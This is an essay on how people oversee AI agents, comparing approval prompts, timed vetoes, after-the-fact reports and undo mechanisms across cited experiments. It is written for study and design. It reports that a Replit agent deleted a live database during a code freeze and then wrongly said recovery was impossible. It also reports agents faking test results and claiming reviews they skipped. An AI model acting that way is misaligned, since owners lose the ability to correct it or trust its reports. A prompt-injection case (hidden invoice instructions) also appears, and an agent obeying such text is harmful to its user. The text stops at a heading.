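Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though participants in one experiment missed 86% of dangerous commands. A developer checking one important change has a different task from a tester who comes across a strange command among dozens of routine ones.

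### Showing what will happen

A better approval prompt can help people judge the requests that remain. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the filename looks normal, so the request gives the user no reason to refuse.

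Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers requests like this, half of them harmless and half of them unsafe. Each person made 12 decisions using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
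| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last version quoted the user's restriction and stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user still had to judge whether this was a violation, but no longer had to work out the connection from a list of events.

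Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it around the consequence had an uncertain further benefit, with an adjusted estimate of a 7.9-percentage-point reduction and a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Where a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the consequence statement.

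Extra information about how an automated aid works does not always help people reject its bad advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people used an aid that recommended manoeuvres. They followed its wrong recommendations 60.6% of the time when they had extra information about how it worked and 51.3% of the time when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explaining how a machine reached its advice may be less useful than describing what will happen if the user agrees.

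Better prompts also take longer to read, and this matters more in ordinary use than in an experiment where half the requests are unsafe. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is unsafe and the rates in the table stay the same. Replacing the short description with the consequence statement would take the owner an extra 4.7 hours over those 1,000 requests and lead them to refuse about 59 more harmless ones. In return, it would have a 31% chance of stopping the single unsafe request. If one request in ten were unsafe, the change would stop about 31 unsafe requests for the same extra 4.7 hours. Detailed prompts therefore stop many more unsafe requests for the same extra time once a filter has removed most of the harmless ones.

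### Approving a plan

Approving a plan replaces many small questions with one larger one, at a point when the user is already thinking about the task. A user who reads "archive the newsletters, then delete everything from before 2024" can easily object to the second part. The 39% rejection rate shows that people use the opportunity to object, but not that they catch dangerous actions more often.

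In Olson and Sarter's terms, a plan can reveal a goal conflict, but plan approval will miss most implementation conflicts because they appear only when the agent chooses a command. The plan to archive the project emails would look fine even if the command also removed them from the colleagues' shared folder. Users may also want to see the work at intermediate points. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment in which 48 people preferred confirming steps during a task to confirming only at the end.

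The agent can also depart from the plan. Software can compare each action with what the user approved and ask again when the two differ. In Yan's simulated day, a plan limited to the user's requests would not have included reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, so both would have triggered a question.

Hossain and colleagues tested software that traced where data had come from and compared each action with the user's restrictions. When the software could block actions, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52. The agent also completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. The software did this without asking anyone, but it needed a clear restriction to enforce. Without the comparison with the user's restrictions, the software caught 30 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. A person who writes "summary totals only" at the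 start may therefore protect the invoices better than one who approves every step.

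## When is a report after the action enough?

When an agent acts first and reports afterward, its work doesn't have to wait for an answer. People can also judge the result itself, rather than a description of the action as they would if the agent asked first, and fix whatever went wrong.

A report after the action is enough only if it is accurate, the owner reads it while there is still time to fix things, and the fix restores what matters. An agent that permanently deletes 200 emails and honestly reports it a second later has met only the first condition.

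### Tasting the cake

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for checking agents' actions afterwards. They argued that people often find it easier to check what code did than to understand the code itself. They compared this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but conceded that for something like an audit report it may be better to check the process.

The argument for reporting afterward is strongest when the permission prompt is uninformative, such as "python3 setup.py", because once the script has run, software can list the files it changed. A full list would also show the kind of extra change that the airline pilots tended to miss, but a report that only confirmed the expected result would leave it out.

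GoEX is a program that carries out an agent's actions and tries to make them reversible. For a web service such as the chat app Slack, it looks up a known reverse for each action. If it has none, it has a language model write one and records whether the reverse worked. This is meant to "allow the LLM to be wrong at most once", but even one mistake is too many if the action is a payroll run. Developers who need a guarantee can restrict the agent to actions whose reverses they have supplied.

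GoEX can undo a database change in two ways. A model can write a reverse command, which GoEX first tests on a small mock database. Or GoEX can make the change inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database keeps or discards as a whole, and leave the transaction open until the user decides whether to keep it.

The open transaction is a form of ask-first, because the change never becomes permanent if the user doesn't answer. But the user can inspect the actual result before approving it, which makes the decision much easier. The drawback is that other people may have to wait to use the database.

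Patil and colleagues described a design and did not measure how often its undo worked.

### Four things called "undo"

| Kind of undo | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a saved state | Software puts back an earlier copy | Moving mail out of the trash | It can erase later work |
| Compensating action | A new action offsets the old one | A refund or an apology | It leaves traces and can fail |
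| Delayed commit | Software holds the action before releasing it | Gmail's Undo Send | It does nothing after the release |
| Containment | Limits cap the damage in advance | An agent that can read mail but not send it | It reverses nothing |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a saved state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Suppose an agent changes a price in an online shop from $40 to $4. The shop's records may still show the old price, but if a customer has already ordered at $4, changing the price back does not restore everything.

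The shop could cancel that order and apologise, which is a compensating action. *POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems built on this idea, though neither can make a customer accept the apology. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a task in advance, and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS has a separate "undo agent" that keeps a list of executed actions and reverses them.

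Gmail's Undo Send is a delayed commit, despite its name. When Google introduced it, Leggett (2009) explained in *New in Labs* that it "can't pull back an email that's already gone". Gmail holds the message for five seconds and treats silence as consent, sending the message even if the sender's browser crashes during that time. Levine (2023), in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*, notes that users can extend the delay, and that the notice on a computer screen reads "Message sent". That wording makes it look like a report after the action, although it is a notice with a veto window.

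A five-second delay can be enough for someone who has just written an email and remembers the attachment. It is much less useful when an agent writes the email, because the owner first has to find out about it and read it. In the earlier example, the owner was watching the screen and still needed 37 seconds to stop an agent, seven seconds more than Gmail's longest delay.

Software can use the delay to check an agent's work even when the owner can't. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps an agent's local changes in a reversible copy, holds its outgoing messages in an outbox, and checks the task as a whole before releasing anything. In one of their examples, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks normal, but together the steps could leak the key.

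Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the agent broke the rules in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of the violations in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Because every task contained a violation, this result doesn't show how often Cordon would delay harmless work, though Chen and colleagues report only modest delays on ordinary tasks.

Containment is the fallback when nothing else will work. Patil and colleagues suggest that a user might accept the risk of an agent sending a pizza to the wrong address but not want it to have access to their bank. GoEX therefore gives the agent access only to services that the user's request mentions. It identifies these services by matching words, so a request that said "leave my bank alone" could conceivably give the agent access to the bank.

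### Thirty days in the trash

Suppose an agent removes 200 old emails on Monday night, and 12 of them are from the owner's lawyer. The agent reports exactly what it did. The owner reads the report on Thursday and spots the mistake.

If the agent moved the emails to Gmail's trash, the owner can move the 12 back in a minute or two. Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages* says users have 30 days to do this. But programs that work with Gmail can also use a command that skips the trash. Google's *Method*, the reference page for that command, says it deletes a message immediately and permanently, and recommends the trash command instead. If the agent used the permanent command, the owner would learn on Thursday which emails were deleted but couldn't recover them.

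The earlier example of a five-minute veto gave the owner a 28.5% chance of stopping a bad deletion. For comparison, suppose the report is accurate with probability 0.9, the owner reads it within 30 days with probability 0.95, and they recognise the mistake with probability 0.5, as before. If restoring from the trash always works, the chance of a full repair is:

*0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.43*

Under these assumptions, a report with a trash folder protects the owner better than a short veto. Without the trash folder, the last number is zero, so the product is also zero.

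A thirty-day recovery period is long enough only if the report prompts the owner to check what the agent trashed. A receipt trashed on 10 January will be permanently deleted by about 9 February, and the owner may not miss it until they do their taxes in April.

On work accounts, an administrator can also recover permanently deleted mail for 25 days, with some exceptions such as drafts, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. Waghmare and Sufi would not count this as exact restoration, because the owner needs someone else's help. It is safer for the owner to withhold the permission the agent needs to delete mail permanently.

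### What a backup can't bring back

A reversible action may become irreversible within an hour. If an agent posts a salary list in a company chat, deleting the message fully undoes the post only until a colleague reads it. After that, the colleague still knows the salaries. If someone has copied the list, the list's owner may not know who else has it.

Later work can also depend on an agent's action. Suppose an agent enters a wrong price in a shared spreadsheet and a salesperson uses it in quotes to ten customers. Restoring the spreadsheet doesn't withdraw the quotes. It may make things worse for a while, because the spreadsheet and the quotes no longer match and nobody can see why.

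Undoing an agent's action can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having someone else edit a file after an agent had edited it. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits. Software that compared the versions could keep the later edit if it was in a separate paragraph, but someone had to resolve overlapping edits. In a database test, removing a table that an agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent's change, so a test that compared only those two states would count the removal as a success.

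An agent's report should say who else has seen or edited what the agent changed, if the software records this. A user who reads "I changed the price at 12:04; nobody has opened the file" would need to correct a mistake differently from one who reads "I changed the price at 12:04; Priya has edited the file twice."

### What can agents roll back today?

Many newer systems return an agent to an earlier point in its work. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together, and supplies information from the earlier attempt so that the agent can try something else. The context is easier to restore because it is only data. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always roll back what an agent has taken in, but only some of what it has done to the outside world. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of 435 works,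 and even fewer had ways to undo outside effects such as payments.

Before an agent can report or undo an action, it has to know whether the action happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pairing a normal run of each task with one in which the server carried out the agent's request but the confirmation never arrived. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but when they did, they succeeded in the matching faulty run only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again repeated the action in 53% of trials, which in a subscription renewal means charging the customer twice.

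The main experiment used two small language models, though Sah and colleagues found a similar gap with newer commercial ones. A better model may not solve the problem, because the agent lacks the information it needs. Attaching a label to each request, so that the server could recognise a repeat, eliminated duplicates on the three services that supported such labels. On other services, an agent could honestly report that it had charged a customer once when it had done so twice.

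Rolling an agent back can cause the same error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe security research in which agents repeated a payment after returning to an earlier checkpoint. The restored state may contain no record of the first payment.

Their own study looked at 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering research questions. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the first mistake would have been enough to fix 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would probably have followed again after a restart, leading to the same failure. A language model classified the runs, so the exact counts are uncertain.

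### How accurate are agents' reports?

An agent's own account of its work often leaves out what the owner most needs to know. Wang and colleagues' paper on failed runs cites research in which coding agents skipped files they had been told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files, so about 54% of all runs ended with a misleading account.

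Another cited experiment planted faults in the tools that agents used. The agents reported 91% of the obvious errors but only 59% of the wrong values that looked plausible. An owner who reads the report is likely to miss plausible wrong values too, since they look just as plausible in a summary.

A report can also be nearly true and still useless. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It gave the account it was using the name "Alex Turner" and never changed it back. It then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. An owner who read those updates would probably have blamed the real Alex for the delay.

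Sometimes no agent writes the final report. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter cut off the lead agent, and the surrounding software issued a final answer in its place.

The software that carries out the agent's commands is a better source for a report than the model, because it can list every command and compare the files before and after. The model can explain why it made each change, but the owner shouldn't have to rely on it for the list of changes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that even an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions.

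### A wrong report about a deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies from a live database. It admitted this when Lemkin questioned it.

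The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). But Lemkin found that the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

The agent reported the damage correctly but was wrong that the data couldn't be recovered. This kind of error is dangerous because an owner who believes the data is gone may not try to recover it until it is too late. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers now get either 7 or 28 days of history for a live database, depending on their plan. On the shorter plan, an owner who believed the agent for a week would no longer be able to recover the data.

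Lemkin had some warning that the agent's reports were unreliable. Before the deletion, he had complained that it was hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports, and misreporting a test's results. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged what it said about the database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes, including better rollback and automatic separation of development databases from live ones. The separation, a form of containment, is probably the most useful change because it protects live data even if the agent ignores a freeze and then gives a false account of what it did.

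According to documentation that The Stack quotes, Replit's rollback discarded everything after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits and the conversation with the agent. Anyone who wanted to work out what had gone wrong would have needed to save that conversation before rolling back.

### Do people check finished work?

Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. But results aren't always easy to check. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. The participants ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

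Errors that are hard to see in the result are a serious problem for act-then-report, because the design depends on results being easier to judge than intentions. Results are easier to judge when a folder has been deleted or a website has crashed. But a program that runs normally and miscalculates one customer's bill in a thousand looks fine to anyone who tries it a few times.

Developers who let agents write most of their code may struggle to review it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that describes these developers as "cognitively distant" from the code, which makes even simple problems hard to find and fix. When someone merges an agent's change into the project's main code, the record shows that they accepted the change but not whether they read it.

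Waghmare and Sufi's paper gives a small example of how this happens. They had an AI system help rate how reversible various tools were, and Sufi approved 139 of its ratings in batches. To their credit, they report that one suggestion treated a browser tool as read-only, missing an option that let it write to a file. If a researcher who studies reversibility can let this through, a busy owner will too.

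Owners can do better by checking a few items properly than by skimming them all. If an agent trashes 200 emails, including 12 from a lawyer, a random sample of 20 has about a 73% chance of containing at least one of the 12. The owner can then search the trash for the rest. Sampling works well when finding one mistake helps the owner find others like it and the emails are still in the trash. It works badly for a single important message, which a sample of this size would miss nine times out of ten.

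### Mistakes that spread, and people who get no report

Early mistakes are especially harmful when the agent reports only at the end. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, the typical mistake occurred 18% of the way through. In a 100-step task, 82 later steps could depend on that mistake before the owner hears about it. If the agent reported every 20 steps, only two could, provided that the owner read the report and caught the problem.

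In 72% of the failed runs, the agents had evidence in the record that contradicted the mistake before the task failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. This suggests having a separate checker read the record while the work is still going on, because a final summary written by the same agents would probably leave the contradiction out.

A more basic objection is that the action may harm other people. Patil and colleagues open with an assistant that sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. The user gets a report, but anyone whose private details were in the email does not, and has no way to undo the action. Patil and colleagues describe containment as a measure of the user's appetite for risk. That is reasonable when the user's own pizza order goes to the wrong address, but a user can't accept a risk on behalf of a stranger.

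Compensation doesn't fully answer this objection either because, as Waghmare and Sufi note, an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. For example, repaying someone whom Michigan's system wrongly accused of fraud would not undo an eviction in the meantime.

An agent can often do the private part of such a job first and report it before anything reaches other people. It can draft the email, work out the refund or prepare the new price list, and the owner can inspect the result and throw it away. Only sending the email, paying the refund or publishing the list has to wait.

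## What happened when the designs were tested side by side?

Most research on human oversight examines one design at a time, so it can show that people approve bad requests or see notices too late, but not whether the same people would have done better under another design. To find out, researchers have to give people the same task and change only how the machine involves them. A few have done this with simulated cars, robots and drones. Their results depend heavily on what they measured, because a design that people like may not help them stop mistakes.

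### A car that announces, reports or asks

In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) put 32 people in a driving simulator, a real Nissan surrounded by screens. The car drove itself, and the participants could not take over. Each person went on four drives of six to eight minutes. On every drive, the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as slowing down, changing lanes or taking another route.

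The drives differed in what the car told the driver:

- On one drive, it explained nothing.
- On another, it announced each action seven seconds in advance, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
- On another, it reported each action within a second of finishing it.
- On another, it explained the situation and asked for approval, for example "Emergency vehicle approaching, pull over and stop?" If the driver said no, the car did not do it.

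The advance notice was an announcement without a veto, because drivers heard about the action in good time but could not cancel it.

After each drive, participants rated the car. At the end, they also ranked the four drives by how much they had trusted it.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trust rating | Higher for announcing than for asking, reporting or explaining nothing |
| Trust ranking | Announcing and asking both ranked above reporting and explaining nothing, with no significant difference between the two |
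| Preference | Higher for announcing than for asking or explaining nothing |
| Anxiety | No significant differences |
| Mental workload | No significant differences |

Du and colleagues show the average for each drive only in graphs and give no effect sizes, but their test statistics allow an estimate. Once stable differences between people are removed, the choice of design accounts for about 13% of the remaining variation in trust ratings and about 11% in preference. Trust was fairly high, averaging 5.64 out of 7 across the four drives.

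Exact averages are available for the first eight people. Haspiel, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations and Expectations*, published them as preliminary results:

| | No explanation | Announced before | Reported after | Asked for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 7) | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Trust rank (1 is best) | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Preference | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
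| Anxiety | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Mental load | 20.3 | 16.6 | 19.3 | 25.6 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The eight people may also be among the later 32, so the pilot is not independent confirmation. It still suggests a plausible trade-off, in which being asked made people slightly less anxious but gave them more to think about.

In *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, told Newman that "explanations after the fact don't seem to do much". The trust ratings support this. The evidence on preference is weaker. Du and colleagues conclude that people preferred announcing an action to reporting it afterwards, but they give no test result for that comparison.

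### Did people really prefer not to be asked?

The preference score averaged people's ratings of how well eight adjectives, including "intelligent", "smart" and "efficient", described the car. It did not measure which car they would choose. People rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the car that announced, perhaps because they thought a capable car would know what to do, but a person who thought this could still want to be asked.

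Each design was also tested with its own three events. For example, the car that asked permission said "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", while the car that announced its actions said "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead." A car that can't make out the lane markings may seem less capable than one that avoids a traffic jam, whether or not it asks permission, so the events could explain some of the difference between the designs.

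It is also unclear what the car did when a driver was asked for permission and didn't answer. Du and colleagues describe this drive as requiring the driver's permission, which suggests the car would not act without an answer. But in explaining what they expected to find, they refer to a "restricted veto time before automatic execution", which suggests it would go ahead unless the driver refused. Drivers had practised answering aloud, so they may rarely have stayed silent.

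The biggest limitation is that the car never did anything wrong. Asking permission is useful because it lets the person refuse a bad action, so here it could only add effort for the driver and make the car seem unsure. The experiment measured attitudes and could not show which design would help people catch errors. Higher trust might even make people worse at catching them, as it seemed to for the airline pilots who put high trust in air traffic control.

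### A robot that chooses the screwdriver

In *The Role of Trust in Proactive Conversational Assistants* (Kraus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021), a machine that acted without asking made a poorer impression. Forty-two people planned two home projects, a wooden nesting box and a copper candle holder, with a humanoid robot sitting beside the screen. At each of a project's five steps, participants chose one of four tools or methods and scored up to 30 points for it. For example, when joining the parts of the nesting box, they earned full marks for a cordless screwdriver and nothing for a nail gun.

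The robot behaved in one of four ways, and each participant met only one of them:

- None: it helped only when the person asked.
- Notification: it offered help, which the person could ignore.
- Suggestion: it recommended an option and asked whether to choose it.
- Intervention: it chose an option, said so with a reason, and moved on to the next step.

With suggestion, the robot asked permission before acting, while with intervention it announced its action without giving the person a veto. With notification, the robot did nothing if the person ignored it, so this design was not notice-then-act, despite its name.

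People rated the notifying robot as more competent and more reliable than the intervening one, but overall trust did not differ significantly. Kraus and colleagues recommend notifying or suggesting over intervening. Their evidence is stronger for notifying, because they report no significant difference in competence or reliability between the suggesting robot, which asked first, and the intervening one. With about ten people for each kind of robot, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

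Trust also rose after the first project for people whose robot notified them or made suggestions, but not significantly for those whose robot intervened. This evidence is limited because the first questionnaire measured trust in autonomous systems generally and the later one measured trust in this robot, so part of the rise could come from the change of subject. Finding a clear rise in one group and an unclear one in another also doesn't establish that the groups differ. *Does It Affect You?* (2022), an experiment with a robot tutor, similarly found that trust grew except when the robot intervened, but it also compared general trust beforehand with trust in the robot afterwards.

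Like the simulated car, the planning robot made no mistakes. Kraus and colleagues had it recommend only the best option, so that incompetence would not affect people's trust. A person who accepted every recommendation would have scored full marks on every step where it helped.

### Whose decision was it?

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict. Drivers rated a car higher when it announced its actions than when it asked permission, but people planning a nesting box rated a robot lower when it went ahead than when it only offered help.

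One possible reason is that the drivers and planners saw their jobs differently. The drivers had handed the driving to the car and knew they no longer needed to watch the road, so a question gave part of that job back to them. The planners had instructions to pick the options they thought best, and they earned points for doing so. When the robot chose for them, it took over their whole task.

Timing may matter too. The car gave seven seconds' warning, while the robot announced a choice as it made it.

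Neither experiment tested these explanations, but the first fits ordinary experience with delegation. Someone who has told an agent to keep their inbox tidy may be happy to read "Archiving 40 newsletters", but would probably be less happy to read "I have declined your sister's invitation", even if they had planned to decline it.

### Four drones and a thirty-second veto

Experiments with drones come closer to measuring whether people stop mistakes. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (2005), Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Most participants were military officers or officers in training. Each person used one of four displays, so only three people used each display.

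| Display | What the computer did | What happened if the operator did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Listed the schedule as text | The drone did not fire |
| Timeline | Drew the schedule as coloured bars | The drone did not fire |
| Timeline with advice | Also pointed out busy periods and recommended delays | The drone did not fire |
| Timeline with automatic firing | Armed and fired by itself after a countdown of up to 30 seconds | The drone fired |

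The automatic firing design was notice-then-act, with a box on the screen that counted down the seconds and let the operator veto. With the other displays, the system did not fire if the operator did nothing. They were not quite ask-first, though, because the operator had to give each command instead of approving one.

Everyone completed a quieter session with seven unexpected events and a busier one with 13. Their overall score rose when they destroyed the right targets and checked the damage, and fell when they made errors. In the quieter session, scores were similar across the displays. In the busier one, people with automatic firing scored significantly higher than those with the advice, but not significantly higher than those with the table or the plain timeline. Automatic firing also reduced the total time drones spent waiting for their operator.

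Some errors were more serious than the score reflects. During each session, messages with an audible alert cancelled some of the targets. An operator who missed the message could still destroy a cancelled target by firing on it or letting the computer fire. Cancelled targets were destroyed this way eight times, seven of them in the busier session. These errors were more common with automatic firing, and more common with the table than with the other two displays, but the differences were not statistically significant.

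According to the summary of the 2005 report, automatic firing led to more of these "catastrophic events". In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a later article on the same experiment, Cummings and Mitchell attribute the errors to automation bias, the habit of accepting what a computer does without looking for evidence against it. This may be right, since an operator who had stopped checking the list of targets would have no reason to use the veto. But the people with the table also destroyed more cancelled targets. Automation bias can't explain their errors, because they had to fire every weapon themselves, but overload could.

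The experiment was too small to settle which design led to fewer errors. In the busier session, each person had about three chances to destroy a cancelled target, so there were about nine per display. If one design led to errors 20% of the time and the other 40% of the time, and the chances were independent, an experiment of this size would still show no more errors with the worse design than with the better one about a quarter of the time.

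The people with automatic firing also seemed to understand the current situation better, perhaps because they had more time to look at the screen. The two accounts disagree about how the researchers measured this. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan say they used an observer's ratings because the participants' answers to questions had proved an unreliable measure. Cummings and Mitchell attribute the same statistical results to those questions. If the finding is right, the operators' better understanding did not clearly reduce the number of wrong targets.

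### When advice makes more work

The display with advice produced the lowest scores in the busier session. It highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once, and recommended asking headquarters to delay some of the attacks. Operators then requested many more delays. They spent so much effort smoothing out the future schedule that they neglected what the drones were doing at the time.

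Cummings and Mitchell treat this display as the one closest to management by consent. But it is a poor test of ask-first, because the computer gave advice about the schedule and never asked permission to fire. The result is more relevant to an email agent that fills its owner's screen with forecasts, such as "You may have 60 messages to review on Thursday". Even an accurate forecast can distract the owner from a deletion that is about to happen.

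An earlier experiment compared consent and exception more directly. In 2002 Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper had 12 people supervise one, two or four simulated drones. People controlled the drones manually, approved the computer's proposals (management by consent), or let it proceed unless they objected (management by exception). The proposals were always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others. According to Cummings and Mitchell, management by consent produced the best performance and situational awareness, but a follow-up by Ruff and other colleagues found no difference.

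Reynolds's master's thesis, *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (2009), also compared the two designs on a drone simulator. The participants were pilots, air traffic controllers and people with a background in human factors. Reynolds found no significant differences in performance, workload or awareness among the groups.

The drone experiments give some, but inconsistent, support for asking first. They also show why a single score can mislead. In the 2005 experiment, the design with the highest score in the busier session was also one of the two with the most wrong targets. An organisation that counted only completed missions would choose that design, but one that cared most about never hitting the wrong target would want a much larger experiment before deciding.

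### Warnings and brakes on real roads

Road accidents provide evidence about actual harm. Some cars only warn the driver of an impending collision and don't brake if the driver does nothing. Others give the same warning and then brake by themselves. Neither type asks permission to brake, but comparing them still shows what happens when a machine acts after a person doesn't respond.

A 2017 study by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found that cars that only gave a warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than similar cars without a warning system. For cars that also braked automatically, the reduction was 50%. For crashes that injured someone, the reductions were 20% and 56%.

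So out of 100 such crashes, a warning alone would prevent 27. Adding automatic braking would prevent another 23, nearly a third of the remaining 73. This assumes the cars and their drivers were otherwise comparable. Cicchino adjusted for several differences but could not assign cars to people at random.

These figures are good evidence for letting a machine act in an emergency when the person doesn't respond, as the combat aircraft does when its pilot fails to pull up. Almost all drivers want to avoid hitting the car in front, so the machine can safely assume that a driver who doesn't respond would want it to brake. A needless stop can also cause an accident, but it usually does less harm than a collision. The figures give little support for letting an email agent delete messages when a countdown runs out, because the agent can't assume that nearly every owner would want the deletion.

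### Tesla drops the confirmation

Tesla has used both designs for lane changes. Its Navigate on Autopilot feature originally suggested a lane change and waited for the driver to confirm it with the indicator stalk. In April 2019 the company gave American drivers the option to turn off this confirmation. With confirmation off, the car alerted the driver and changed lanes unless the driver cancelled.

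Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, tried the new setting and reported in May 2019 that the car sometimes cut in too close in front of other vehicles and that its testers often had to intervene. This was a road test, not a controlled comparison, but it shows how the driver's task had changed. A driver who was unsure about a gap could simply not answer under the old design, but now had to notice the problem and act before the car moved over.

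Comparing accidents among drivers who kept the confirmation and those who turned it off would not settle which design is safer, because cautious drivers might be more likely to keep it and people might turn it off mainly on quiet roads. The comparison of Claude Code users with and without auto mode has the same weakness. Tesla could have learned more by turning the confirmation off for a random half of the drivers willing to try either setting.

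### What an absent owner changes

In all the laboratory experiments, the participant sat in front of the machine the whole time, so none tested what happens when the owner is away.

The effect of absence can be calculated. Let *s* be the probability that the owner sees a message and deals with it in time. Let *r* be the probability that an owner who sees a bad action stops it. Suppose that *r* is the same for both designs, that a stop always works, and that a question the owner misses stays unanswered. The share of bad actions that go ahead is then:

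- Ask-first: *s*(1 − *r*)
- Notice-then-act: 1 − *sr*

The share of bad actions that go ahead is higher under notice-then-act than under ask-first by 1 − *s*, the probability that the owner doesn't respond. With the earlier figures of *s* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.5, 30% of bad actions go ahead under ask-first and 70% under notice-then-act. Ask-first also leaves 40% of harmless actions undone only because nobody answered, while notice-then-act lets them go ahead.

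In the laboratory, *s* was close to 1, so this gap nearly vanished. Any remaining difference in errors would have had to come from *r*, which may not be the same for both designs. People might read a notice more carefully than a permission prompt because they know the action will go ahead without them, or less carefully because they don't have to press anything.

How much this matters depends on how often the owner is there. If the owner is there 95% of the time (*s* = 0.95) and people stop half of the bad actions they are asked about, they would need to stop about 55% of the bad actions they are notified about for the two designs to be equally safe. A well-designed notice might achieve that small improvement. If *s* is 0.6, no improvement would be enough, because even an owner who stopped every bad action they saw would let 40% through under notice-then-act, compared with 30% under ask-first.

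### An experiment with an email agent

None of these experiments used an agent built on a language model. To compare a timed veto with ask-first for such an agent, researchers could give volunteers a realistic inbox and an agent that tidies it for two weeks. The agent's messages would go to the volunteers' own phones, so some would arrive while people were asleep, driving or in a meeting.

The researchers would randomly assign each volunteer to one of three designs: ask-first, a five-minute veto or a one-day veto. The messages would be identical across designs except for the last line, such as "Delete these?" or "I'll delete these at three unless you object." The software, not the model, would hold each command until the volunteer answered or the time ran out.

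Most of the proposed deletions would be harmless, but four per volunteer would be clearly wrong, such as deleting a message from a lawyer or a ticket for next week's flight. Volunteers would start with a bonus and lose part of it for every important email that was deleted. They would also lose a little if the inbox stayed full, because otherwise they could refuse every deletion without losing anything.

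The software would record whether each volunteer opened the message, how long they looked at it and what they did. This would separate mistakes people never saw from those they saw and let through. The researchers should also count the harmless deletions that never happened and the time volunteers spent on messages.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the drone study. Suppose half of the bad deletions go ahead under ask-first and 65% under a timed veto. If decisions were independent, the researchers would need about 170 bad deletions for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But someone who misses one mistake is more likely to miss the next. With four bad deletions per person and a correlation of 0.3 between one person's decisions, they would need about 80 people for each design, or 240 for all three.

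## Which designs do today's agents use, and what do the rules require?

Companies that sell agents had to choose their defaults before anyone had run an experiment like that. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in use in April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while working. Since then, automated reviewers have taken over much of the approving in coding agents.

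### Claude Code stops asking by default

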